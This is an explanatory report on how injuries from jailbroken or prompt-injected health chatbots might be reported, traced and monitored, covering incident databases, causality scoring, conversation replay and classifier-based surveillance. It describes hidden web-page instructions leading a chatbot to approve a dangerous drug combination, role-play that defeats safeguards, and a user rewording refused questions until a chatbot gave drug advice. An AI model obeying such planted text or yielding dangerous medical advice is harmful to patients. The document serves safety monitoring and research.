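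So at least half of the recalled devices in each study had no matching report. Manufacturers may have found some of these faults themselves before anyone was hurt. Researchers may also have missed some reports, because matching them to devices is hard. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 regulatory databases and found that most do not mark which devices use AI. Researchers therefore have to search by product and company name, which can differ between countries. This probably helps explain why the study of 691 devices found 489 reports while Babic and colleagues found 943 for an overlapping group of devices.

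### ECRI's top hazard of 2026

In January 2026, ECRI, an American non-profit that investigates safety incidents and tests medical equipment, published a prominent warning about medical chatbots, *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. ECRI uses "misuse" to mean relying on a general chatbot for medical decisions, so the ranking is not about jailbreaks.

According to Advisory Board (2026), a health-care research firm, ECRI finds candidates for its hazard list by investigating incidents, testing devices, observing hospitals, reading the literature and talking to people in the field. ECRI's staff and outside advisers then choose ten, weighing severity, frequency, breadth, insidiousness, public profile and preventability. Blum reports in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care tops 2026 Health Tech Hazard* that ECRI also draws on surveys of its members.

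ECRI's 2026 list of health technology hazards is based on expert judgement. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* explains that the list ranks hazards by urgency, and that the top ones are not necessarily those known to cause the most frequent or severe incidents. The ranking therefore doesn't show that chatbots injure more people than misconnected syringes and tubing, which came fifth.

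The evidence in ECRI's announcement consists of bad chatbot answers, including wrong diagnoses and invented body parts. In one of ECRI's own tests, a chatbot approved placing an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which could burn the patient. According to the Betsy Lehman Center, ECRI tested only general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, not health products such as ChatGPT Health.

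Judging the hazard this way is still reasonable. ECRI also publishes a list of patient-safety concerns, and Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats* explains that "insidiousness" in that list means how hard a problem is to recognise or correct. A list based only on injury reports would favour visible hazards over bad advice, which is hard to see. The weak point is "public profile", because news coverage can help move a hazard up the list.

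In August 2026, ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network to capture and investigate AI errors in patient care (ECRI, 2026). In November it said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals. It was looking for American hospitals to help, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). ECRI's chief executive also urged hospitals to decide, when they buy an AI device, how they will detect failures and who can take it offline. Neither project has an obvious way to reach someone who uses a general chatbot at home.

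### Public incident databases

Anyone can submit an account of harm from any kind of AI to the AI Incident Database. Report 6852 in the database is a Korea JoongAng Daily story, *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), about Lee and colleagues' tampering experiment. The experiment used invented patients, so nobody could have been hurt.

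The story in the database also gets the laboratory result wrong. It reports that the manipulated advice persisted in more than 80% of cases for all three models, but the figure was 69.4% overall and much lower for Claude 3 Haiku.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor, which sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it might. Its entry *AI Chatbots Found to Give Inaccurate and Risky Health Advice* covers a large study led by Oxford University, classes it as an incident, and lists injury and death as the types of harm. The explanation, which is marked as AI-generated, says the chatbots' answers "have led or could lead to health harm" and then treats this as harm that has already happened.

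The study is almost certainly one that Bean and colleagues published in 2026. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* lists it among the studies whose participants only pretended to be patients. It is useful evidence about how people use chatbots, but it contains no injuries or deaths to count.

These two entries show that a simple count would mix experiments with injuries, though they don't show what share of either collection comes from experiments. This would be a particular problem in a search for jailbreaks, because security researchers publish attacks far more readily than victims report them, and one experiment can produce a dozen news stories. Entries about prompt injection might rise only because researchers had presented attacks at a conference. Before running any statistics, an analyst would have to read every entry, remove those without a real patient,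 and group stories about the same event.

In spring 2026, the researcher Reiter asked colleagues for data on real harm from health chatbots. He found that voluntary collections of such cases had very uneven coverage, because most people have never heard of them, and thought health-care providers' own records were probably the best source. A Danish study he cites searched psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 and found 38 cases in which chatbot use had caused harm, for example by reinforcing delusions or mania. These cases involved fewer than 0.1% of the service's patients. Clinicians had recorded the harm in their ordinary notes, so the researchers could find it without anyone filing a report.

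Reiter does not say that any of the 38 cases involved a defeated safeguard. There is also no report of a patient injured through a jailbreak in ECRI's announcement, the two database entries, or the cases that Babic and colleagues and Reuters recount. None of these sources was designed to find such injuries, so we can conclude little from them about whether any have happened.

### Who has to report

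In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals are required to report to MAUDE only if the product is a medical device. Babic and colleagues explain that reports are normally due within 30 days, or within 5 if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

The same rules count user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, alongside failures and poor design or labelling. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the duty just by saying the user did something wrong. It could still argue that a jailbreak is deliberate and so not an "error". But a safeguard that a paragraph of role-play can defeat is arguably badly designed, and the rules cover poor design too.

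In the European Union, device manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities. Ong and colleagues found that each country still kept its own database of adverse events, because the incident-reporting part of EUDAMED, the EU's shared device database, was not yet in use. If a planted web page led to one patient being injured in each of ten countries, each authority might see only one odd case.

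General consumer chatbots mostly fall outside these rules. Whether a product is a device depends largely on its maker's intended use, and the makers of general chatbots do not sell them for diagnosis or treatment. ECRI says that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok are not regulated as medical devices. According to an OpenAI analysis that ECRI cites, more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. If another company built a diagnostic product on one of the same models, that product could be a device, and the same jailbreak could then lead to a mandatory report for that product but not for the general chatbot.

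In April 2026, Reiter wrote that chatbots had no reporting requirement comparable to the one for medicines and devices. The nearest European equivalent is in the EU's AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the European Commission's AI Office about serious incidents, including serious harm to a person's health. This could cover an injury from a jailbroken consumer chatbot, but only if the company found out about it.

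### Who would know enough to report

To write a useful report, someone must know both that a patient was hurt and that a chatbot gave advice before the injury. After a jailbreak, different parties often hold these two facts. The developer may have the conversation but will not usually learn what happened to the user, while the hospital treats the injury without seeing the conversation.

*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives three general reasons why device harms go unreported: people fail to connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is not customary. We can only infer how these reasons would apply to each kind of jailbreak from how the attacks work and how people report harm from drugs and devices.

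A user who defeated the safeguards himself is the most likely person to connect the advice with the injury, but he may not report it because he expects blame, fears losing his account, or was asking about an illegal drug. He may also see no reason to complain, since the chatbot gave him the answer he wanted. Reports on the glucose monitor suggest that users' openness would vary. One user told the company that he had used an expired cartridge of test strips, and another refused to help it investigate. Admitting to using an expired cartridge is much easier than admitting to tricking a chatbot into giving an opioid dose, so users who did the latter seem more likely to stay silent than to report it.

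If the user says nothing or has died, a report depends on a relative finding the conversation on his phone or a doctor asking where he got the dose. Some users will not realise they got round a safeguard, because they only asked again in different words. These users have less to hide and could report the answer as ordinary bad advice.

Embarrassment is hardly a problem for a victim of tampering, but the advice she sees looks normal. Most of the specialists who made harmful decisions in Barrit and colleagues' experiment noticed nothing unusual, and she has less training. She would probably discover the mistake only if a pharmacist or doctor pointed it out. Even then, she might remember reading the advice "online" and not mention a chatbot.

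As a hypothetical example, suppose planted advice injures 200 patients. If a quarter of them learn that the advice was wrong, half of those connect it with the chatbot, and a tenth of those send a report, the regulator receives two or three reports. At the 94% under-reporting rate typical of drug reactions, it would receive 12.

A single report could still be very valuable if it led the developer to the planted text, because the developer could then search its other conversations for the same text and find patients who had never suspected anything. But someone at the company would have to take the report seriously, and Doctronic's support desk closed tickets filed by professional testers.

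If a manipulated answer in a clinical note leads to an injury, the doctor who treats it may blame the medicine or the illness. A colleague who notices that the software's summaries are unreliable may simply stop reading them. Babic and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a triage tool that doctors find unhelpful and ignore, so neither they nor the manufacturer files a report. Fierce Healthcare reports that ECRI ranked poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its patient-safety concerns for 2026, and a culture of blame eighth.

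Hospitals have an advantage over people at home because the source document, the software's draft, the signed note and the patient's outcome may all be in the same record system. A safety team could then work out what happened without relying on anyone's memory. The hospital would be legally required to report harm only if the software counts as a device, and software that only drafts notes may not be one.

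These differences would produce differential reporting, which can hide a signal from the reporting odds ratio.

### What a useful report would contain

The forms used for devices leave out much of what an investigator of a chatbot would need. A better form could divide the work between the person who reports and the developer:

| Field | Who could supply it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Application, with the date and time of the conversation | Patient | Narrows down the model version |
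| Conversation identifier or saved copy | Patient, through a button in the application | Lets an investigator read the exchange |
| The advice, in the reporter's own words | Patient or clinician | Allows coding even if the log is gone |
| What the patient did next, and when | Patient | Separates a harmful answer from an injury |
| The injury, and in another field, whether the reporter suspects the advice | Patient or clinician | Stops an unrelated death from counting as one the chatbot caused |
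| Whether the chatbot first refused to answer | Patient or log | Suggests that the user got past a safeguard |
| Web pages, files, images or notes the chatbot read | Log, or patient for her own uploads | Suggests tampering by a third party |
| Reporter's role, and whether the chatbot was used at home or in a clinic | Reporter | Fills two of the gaps that Babic and colleagues found |
| Model version, filters and local installation | Developer | Lets analysts count reports at several levels |
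| Reference number of any related report | Anyone | Helps remove duplicates without deleting other victims |

Only a few of these fields should be compulsory. Drug regulators generally accept a report that identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected product and an event, and they ask for the rest later. A patient who had to supply the model version before submitting the form would probably give up.

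The question about a refusal needs careful wording. Answering yes to "Did you try to bypass the safety features?" means admitting wrongdoing, and many people who reworded a question would honestly answer no. "Did the chatbot decline to answer at first?" is easier to answer truthfully and gives the investigator much of the same information.

Anonymous reporting would help with fear of blame, but it makes reports harder to check. In one of the 266 device reports, an anonymous reporter alleged that insulin-dosing software lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively. The reporter mentioned one death but gave no details of particular cases, and the manufacturer could not confirm any of the claims.

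If an anonymous chatbot report included a conversation identifier, an investigator could check the report by reading the exchange, without knowing who sent it. The developer could probably still trace the identifier to an account. A user who feared losing that account would need an independent body to receive the report and request the log, and a rule that stopped the company from punishing him for what the log contained.

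## Tracing a patient's injury to a chatbot's answer

A report that names both a chatbot and an injury is only grounds for suspecting that the chatbot contributed to the injury, even if the report includes the saved conversation. Drug-safety reviewers have the same difficulty with almost every report, and chatbot investigators could borrow much of their approach.

### How reviewers judge a drug case

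As in the example of the man who fainted after starting a migraine drug, reviewers look at the timing, other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug (a "dechallenge") or restarted it (a "rechallenge"). If the reaction returns on restarting, called a "positive rechallenge", that is especially strong evidence, but doctors can rarely justify restarting a drug that may have harmed the patient. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, found evidence of a positive rechallenge in only 0.4% of nearly 1.5 million American reports from 2024.

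Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*, a guide from the Swedish centre that works with the World Health Organization (WHO) on drug monitoring, sorts cases into six categories:

| WHO-UMC category | What the case looks like |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and recovery after stopping; no disease or other drug explains the event; the event is a specific, recognised disorder; a positive rechallenge if the reviewer needs one |
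| Probable | Reasonable timing and recovery after stopping; another cause is unlikely |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another cause could explain the event; information about stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other plausible causes |
| Conditional | Reviewers need more data or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

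The man's case would be "probable" if the fainting ended when he stopped the migraine drug and nothing else was likely to have caused it, and "possible" if he was also taking a blood-pressure pill.

The other common method is the Naranjo score, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. The reviewer answers ten questions, scoring zero for any unknown answer, and adds up the points. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs, gives the thresholds: 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

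Reviewers using the same method can still disagree. Their agreement is measured with kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. According to LiverTox, Naranjo's team reached kappas of 0.64 to 0.71 on 63 cases, but two reviewers of 225 Spanish liver cases reached only 0.17. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre warns that these methods can't prove that a drug caused an event.

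### Four links instead of one

For a drug, the reviewer judges one link, between the drug and the illness. A reviewer tracing an injury to a jailbroken chatbot must judge four: from the attack to the harmful output, from the output to the patient's belief, from the belief to the patient's action, and from the action to the injury. If the reviewer were 80% sure of each link, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance that all four held would be 41%.

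Most of Naranjo's questions have a rough equivalent for chatbots:

| Naranjo question | Yes | No | Closest question about a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier reports establish this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Has the same attack produced this answer in other confirmed cases? |
| 2. Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the patient read the answer before acting, and act before falling ill? |
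| 3. Did the patient improve after stopping the drug? | +1 | 0 | Did the patient improve after giving up the advice? |
| 4. Did the event return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Does the harmful answer return when an investigator reruns the conversation? |
| 5. Could something else have caused the event? | −1 | +2 | Could an illness, another source of advice or the patient's own plans explain it? |
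| 6. Did the event return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Does the harmful answer return when neutral text replaces the suspected attack? |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | Does the log contain the harmful answer? |
| 8. Did the severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Do stronger versions of the attack produce the answer more often? |
| 9. Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | Has the patient acted on a chatbot's advice before? |
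| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Do tests confirm the injury, and receipts the action? |

Adding up the scores on the chatbot version of Naranjo's scale would be a mistake, because questions 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8 concern only the chatbot's output. Favourable answers to those five would give 6 points, enough for a rating of "probable" without any evidence that the patient followed the advice. It would be better to give each link in the causal chain its own WHO-UMC category and rate the whole case no higher than its weakest link.

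Stopping a treatment is less informative about a chatbot than about a drug. If a patient recovers after she stops taking a supplement that a chatbot recommended, her recovery is evidence that the supplement harmed her, but not that she took it because of the chatbot.

Alternative causes are harder to rule out, because they can explain what the patient did as well as the injury. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. A reviewer would have to consider that epilepsy sometimes kills people who take their medicine, and that she may already have decided to stop. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a man who says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. A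 reviewer would have to estimate how much earlier treatment would have helped him. Law360's summaries mention no jailbreak in either case.

Even a complete chat log may not show whether the chatbot caused the injury. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a woman whose logs showed how ChatGPT had reflected her delusions. She had never had psychosis before, but she was short of sleep, took a prescribed stimulant and was prone to magical thinking. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who published a case of new psychosis in a chatbot user, say it is unclear how often chatbots bring on psychosis and how often they worsen existing psychosis.

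### Replaying the conversation

Chatbots are much easier to investigate than drugs at the first link, from attack to output. In a replay, an investigator runs a logged conversation again on the same model version to see whether the harmful output recurs. This serves the same purpose as a rechallenge, and the investigator can repeat it hundreds of times without risk to anyone. Replay is a form of the reproducibility test that Balendran and colleagues proposed for medical AI.

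In an invented example, a woman on a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen. The chatbot opens a web page containing hidden instructions and tells her that the combination is safe. A week later she is in hospital with internal bleeding. An investigator replays her conversation 20 times with the original page and 20 times with neutral text in place of the hidden instructions. The chatbot gives the harmful advice in 14 of the first 20 replays and none of the second 20.

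If the hidden text made no difference, the chance of all 14 harmful answers falling in the group with the hidden text would be about 1 in 600,000. The replays therefore show that the text makes this version give the harmful advice in this conversation. The rate of harmful answers is less certain. Its 95% interval is about 46% to 88% with the hidden text and 0% to 17% without it.

The replays don't establish the other three links. The woman may already have been taking ibuprofen for years, and blood thinners can cause bleeding on their own. A receipt for ibuprofen from the day after the conversation, or a message to her sister repeating the chatbot's advice, would help more with these links than more replays would. The experiment in which manipulated advice misled neurocritical-care physicians shows that such advice can change decisions, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot's advice changed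 this woman's decision.

Results would often be less clear, because chatbots also give bad advice without an attack. Suppose the harmful advice appeared in 10 replays with the hidden text and 6 without it. By these counts, the text would account for about 40% of the harmful answers in the first group, but chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the investigator would need many more replays.

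The same comparison could help with the user route. An investigator could replace a user's role-play with a plain question and see whether the answer changes. If the plain question produced the dangerous dose just as often, the safeguard was failing even without the role-play, and a coder could record the answer as the chatbot's mistake.

### What can prevent a useful replay

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can produce different answers. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but Ha and colleagues found that models' answers still varied between runs at a temperature of zero. In any case, an investigator should use the same temperature as the patient's chatbot.

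Because of this randomness, a replay can fail to reproduce a harmful answer that the chatbot did give. If the answer appears 5% of the time, 20 replays have a 36% chance of missing it, and the investigator would need 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the original answer is in the log, failed replays cast doubt on its suspected cause but not on whether the chatbot gave it.

A replay also needs everything that shaped the original answer, including the developer's instructions, the filters, any web pages as they stood that day, and whatever the chatbot had stored about the user. Much of this is invisible to the patient and won't appear in a screenshot of the conversation. The developer may also have retired the model. Regulators could require developers to keep old versions and their settings for a fixed period.

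The death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, shows that much can remain uncertain even when the chat logs survive. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports his parents' claim that ChatGPT encouraged him to take the sedative Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Their lawsuit says the combination of those drugs and alcohol killed him. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026) reports that the complaint includes screenshots up to the morning of his death. It also says he once told his mother that ChatGPT "had to be right", which is evidence that he believed its answers.

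A reviewer would still have to consider whether he would have taken Xanax anyway, since he had been asking about drug combinations for more than a year. Replaying his last conversation would be difficult because OpenAI says the version of ChatGPT he used is no longer available. The lawsuit also alleges that ChatGPT had saved details of his drug use and drew on them in its recommendations, so the conversation might go differently without that memory.

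It is also unclear whether this was a jailbreak. A news story in the AI Incident Database says that when ChatGPT refused his questions, he reworded them until it answered. His parents' complaint says that ChatGPT refused at first and began to give drug advice after OpenAI launched a new model. Trying his refused and successful wordings on the old and new models, if OpenAI still has them, could help separate the two explanations.

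Privacy is another obstacle, because someone has to handle a patient's health conversations. Balendran and colleagues suggest restricting access to sensitive reports, or using synthetic data in place of real records. Investigators could still replay a conversation under restricted access, but not with synthetic data, because changing a patient's age, medicines or wording could change the chatbot's answer. Nobody can match fully anonymous logs to hospital records. The developer could run the replays itself without releasing the log, but it has an interest in the result, so an independent investigator should choose the tests and read the raw answers.

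### A poisoning with no chat log

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a poisoning that followed advice from ChatGPT. The report, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, mentions no jailbreak or prompt injection. The case is useful here because the doctors could study the patient thoroughly but never saw his conversation with ChatGPT.

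A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. He told staff he took no medicines or supplements. His blood test showed an unusually high chloride level because large amounts of bromide registered as chloride on the hospital's test. This result led the doctors and a poison centre to suspect bromide poisoning, a common cause of psychosis in the early twentieth century.

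The patient became more paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape, and the hospital held him for psychiatric treatment. Once he improved, he said he had read about the dangers of table salt and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months using sodium bromide, obtained online, in place of salt. He recovered over a three-week stay and was still well, without antipsychotic medicine, two weeks after discharge.

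The link between bromide and his illness is strong. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. The case scores 6 points on Naranjo's scale for the earlier reports of bromide poisoning, the timing, his recovery, the toxic level and the laboratory evidence. The question about other causes could raise this to 8, or lower it to 5 if the reviewer thinks his vitamin B12 deficiency might explain the psychosis. All of these scores count as "probable". LiverTox notes that reviewers may also give the 2 points for a positive rechallenge without doing one, if the drug is already well known to cause the reaction and a rechallenge would be unethical. This could make the case "definite".

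The link between ChatGPT and the bromide is much weaker, perhaps "possible". The doctors had only the man's account, and he had planned to cut out chloride before he asked ChatGPT. They worked out from the dates that he had used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

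This test makes his story more believable, but the question and the ChatGPT version were both guesses. Eichenberger and colleagues say they will never know for certain what he read. They think ChatGPT probably suggested the swap for some other purpose, such as cleaning. The log of his conversation would show whether he said he meant to eat the substitute, and whether he pushed past a warning or a refusal. Without the log, nobody can tell whether the chatbot gave dangerous dietary advice or a correct answer about chemistry that he misapplied.

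### Language models as case reviewers

Experts need a long time to judge cases this carefully, and the FDA received more than two million drug reports in 2025. Several teams have therefore tested whether language models can judge if a drug caused the harm described in a report.

Ha and colleagues gave four models 55 reports containing 337 drug-event pairs. The experts agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.762. The models' kappas against the experts ranged from 0.368 to 0.641, depending on the model and the prompt, and their accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 80.4%. The experts had rated 60.8% of the pairs "unlikely", so a program that always answered "unlikely" would have been more accurate than the lowest-scoring combination of model and prompt.

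Ha and colleagues suggest having models sort cases first and sending those labelled "possible" to experts for careful review. But in their own results, the best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave that label to only 28% of the pairs that experts had rated "possible". It labelled 41% of them "unlikely" and 32% "probable", so most of the doubtful cases would not get that review.

Studies using the Naranjo score also give mixed results. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) tested small medical models on 150 reports, and the best combination matched the experts' category in 64%. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) found that the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 matched it in only 45%, partly because the model often treated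 the event as having followed the drug when the report gave no dates. Choosing a temperature separately for each report raised agreement to 72% in a set of 100 reports. But this choice relied on the experts' answers to the same reports, which a regulator would not have for a new case.

*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) reports the highest agreement among the Naranjo studies. Its system divided the work among four software agents and matched the experts' category for 79.4% of 1,562 pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. However, a person turned the agents' reasoning into scores, and a single report supplied 24% of the pairs. The kappa was only 0.269 on the question about alternative causes.

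Human experts are an uncertain standard too. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues cite a study in which five senior experts judged 31 pairs and agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.05).

None of these studies used chatbot reports, so they do not show that models could sort such reports reliably. Newer models may do better, but they cannot recover dates or conversations that nobody saved. Alternative causes, a weak point in drug reports, would be harder to judge in chatbot reports because the reviewer has to explain the patient's decision as well as the illness. A log from a tampered conversation may also contain the attacker's instructions, which the reviewing model might follow.

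For now, models would be more useful for preparing cases than for deciding them. They could note whether the chatbot had first refused, list the web pages it had opened, and group reports that share the same suspicious text. Grouping would help because a signal typically requires more than one case report, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*. If 30 patients' logs contained the same hidden paragraph, an investigator could replay all 30 conversations with and without it. The experts could then spend their time on what those patients did next.

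## Counting conversations and monitoring them directly

If 30 patients' logs contain the same hidden paragraph, the attack reached at least 30 people. A regulator would also want to know how many conversations were attacked, how many produced dangerous answers, and how many patients followed the chatbot's advice. Reporting databases contain none of these numbers. The company or hospital that runs a chatbot can find some of them by logging every conversation and searching the logs, without waiting for a complaint.

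### Four denominators

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations in a month. Attackers, including users who jailbreak it themselves, interfere with 200 of these, and 125 of the 200 contain harmful output. Twelve people act on that output and 3 of them come to harm. All the figures are invented, and to keep the example simple, no harmful answer arises without an attack. Dividing the 3 injuries by each of the other counts gives very different rates:

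| Denominator | Count | Injury rate | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | 3 per million | The risk in ordinary use |
| Attacked conversations | 200 | 1.5% | The danger of an attack |
| Harmful outputs | 125 | 2.4% | The chance that a harmful answer ends in injury |
| People who acted on one | 12 | 25% | The danger of following the advice |

A company could truthfully announce three injuries per million conversations even if its safeguards failed against most attacks. This rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. If ordinary use doubled and the number of attacks stayed the same, the rate would halve, but just as many people would be hurt.

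The operator knows the number of conversations almost exactly, but not always the number of patients, because one person could have fifty anonymous conversations. Doctronic said its public chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats and was anonymous by default, in a proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

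Operators have to estimate the number of attacked conversations and harmful outputs, usually with software that looks for suspicious wording or dangerous advice. Failed jailbreaks are easier to count because they often leave a refusal in the log. An instruction planted in a web page doesn't appear in what the patient typed, so operators can count it only if they saved the page.

Operators rarely learn how many people acted on an answer. They could ask users a week later, but people who were badly hurt, or who had jailbroken the chatbot, would be among the least likely to reply.

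### What Sentinel has that chatbots lack

Drug regulators can get much closer to the number of people who acted. When an American pharmacy fills an insured patient's prescription, the insurance claim records the drug, strength, quantity and date. If a hospital later treats the patient for bleeding, another claim records the diagnosis. The FDA's Sentinel network uses records like these for active surveillance, which means looking for harm in the records of a defined population instead of waiting for reports.

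The insurers and health systems in Sentinel keep their patients' records on their own computers, in a common format. The FDA sends them a program, and they run it and return mostly summary results. The FDA can then count how many people received a drug and how many of them were later diagnosed with a particular illness, even if no doctor suspected the drug. A filled prescription is much better evidence of exposure than a chatbot's answer on a screen, though it doesn't prove that the patient took the drug.

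Insurance claims don't record chatbot conversations, so to build similar data, an operator could ask volunteers for permission to link their accounts to their health records. If 50,000 volunteers each had 20 conversations in a year, they would produce the million conversations in the example, and 3 of the volunteers would be harmed. The group would also have several thousand hospital admissions for other reasons, so the 3 injuries would be very hard to pick out.

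The volunteers would be more useful for estimating how often people follow a chatbot's advice, because ordinary recommendations are common enough to study in a group of that size. An analyst could then multiply that rate by the count of harmful outputs, assuming people follow bad advice about as often as good advice.

### Why most flags are wrong

An operator cannot have people read a million conversations to count harmful outputs, so it uses a classifier, a program that flags conversations likely to be harmful. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones (a specificity of 99.9%). In one month it flags 1,100 of 1,000,000 conversations.

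The number of flags is not the number of harmful conversations, because the classifier makes both kinds of mistake. The standard correction is:

harmful share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

= (0.0011 − 0.001) ÷ (0.8 − 0.001) = 0.000125

This comes to about 125 harmful conversations in the million. The classifier caught about 100 of them and missed 25. It also flagged 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about 9% of its flags were correct.

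The estimate depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | False flags | Estimated harmful conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 500 | 750 | 55% |
| 99.90% | 1,000 | 125 | 9% |
| 99.89% | 1,100 | 0 | 0% |

If the specificity were 99.89% instead of 99.90%, the estimate would fall from 125 to zero. To measure specificity to within that hundredth of a percentage point, reviewers would have to label roughly 384,000 harmless conversations. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If it were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate would rise only to 167.

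Even if the operator knew the specificity exactly, chance variation would make a month with 1,100 flags compatible with anything from about 44 to 207 harmful conversations. The specificity can also change with the questions people ask. In flu season, more parents ask about children's doses of paracetamol, and a classifier that tends to flag questions about doses may flag more of these harmless conversations.

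Developers who publish figures on rare conversations face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to measure and that small changes in method can change the numbers considerably. An error of 0.07 percentage points in a classifier's false-positive rate could by itself produce a figure of this size. Jailbreaks, which the estimate does not cover, are probably harder to recognise than signs of distress because some attackers try to avoid notice.

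### Reading a sample

The remedy is for people to read some of the conversations. Reviewers would need 55 hours to read all 1,100 flagged conversations at three minutes each. They would find the 100 or so that are really harmful, so the operator would no longer need to know the specificity.

They still have to estimate how many the classifier missed. If they read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from the 998,900 unflagged ones, they will probably find no cases, because a sample of that size would contain an average of only 0.25 missed cases. When a sample of n contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. This "rule of three" comes from setting the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the rate p. Here it allows up to 3 in 10,000, or about 300 missed conversations. After 500 more hours of reading, the reviewers would know only that the total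 was between 100 and 400.

Reviewers can do better by reading more of the conversations where the classifier is likely to be wrong. Suppose 20 of the 25 missed cases are among the 5,000 conversations that the classifier came closest to flagging. If reviewers read a random half of those 5,000, they should find about 10 missed cases, which they would double to estimate 20 for the group. They would still need a small random sample of everything else, since the classifier might give an unfamiliar attack a very low score.

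Each day, 40 million people reportedly ask ChatGPT about health. If each had one such conversation, this classifier would wrongly flag about 40,000 conversations a day. Reading them all would take 2,000 hours, so reviewers at this scale would have to sample the flagged conversations too.

Reviewers also need more than the transcript. A reviewer who skims a fluent answer may notice nothing wrong, as happened with most of the neurocritical-care physicians whom hostile advice misled. It would help to give each reviewer the web pages the chatbot read and an independent dosing reference, and to have two people read some of the same conversations separately.

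### Testing every week without too many false alarms

Once reviewers have confirmed which answers are harmful, the operator can compare the running total each week with the number expected at the application's usual rate. Suppose an application normally gives one confirmed piece of dangerous dosing advice in every 250,000 conversations. Reviewers would then expect 4 cases in a million conversations, but suppose they find 11.

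If the operator had planned to look only once, 9 cases would have been enough to pass the usual 5% test. But an operator who checks every week has many chances to be fooled by a bad run. Sequential tests allow for this by setting a higher threshold. The version used for drug and vaccine safety compares how well two explanations fit the count: that the true rate is the expected one, or that it is whatever rate fits the data best. With N cases observed and E expected, and N larger than E, the log-likelihood ratio is:

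LLR = E − N + N × ln(N ÷ E) = 4 − 11 + 11 × ln(2.75) = 4.13

*A Maximized Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Kulldorff et al., 2011) gives critical values for this test. If monitoring will continue until 20 cases would be expected, and the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, the critical value is about 3.63. Ten cases would give 3.16, which is too low, so the eleventh case raises the alarm.

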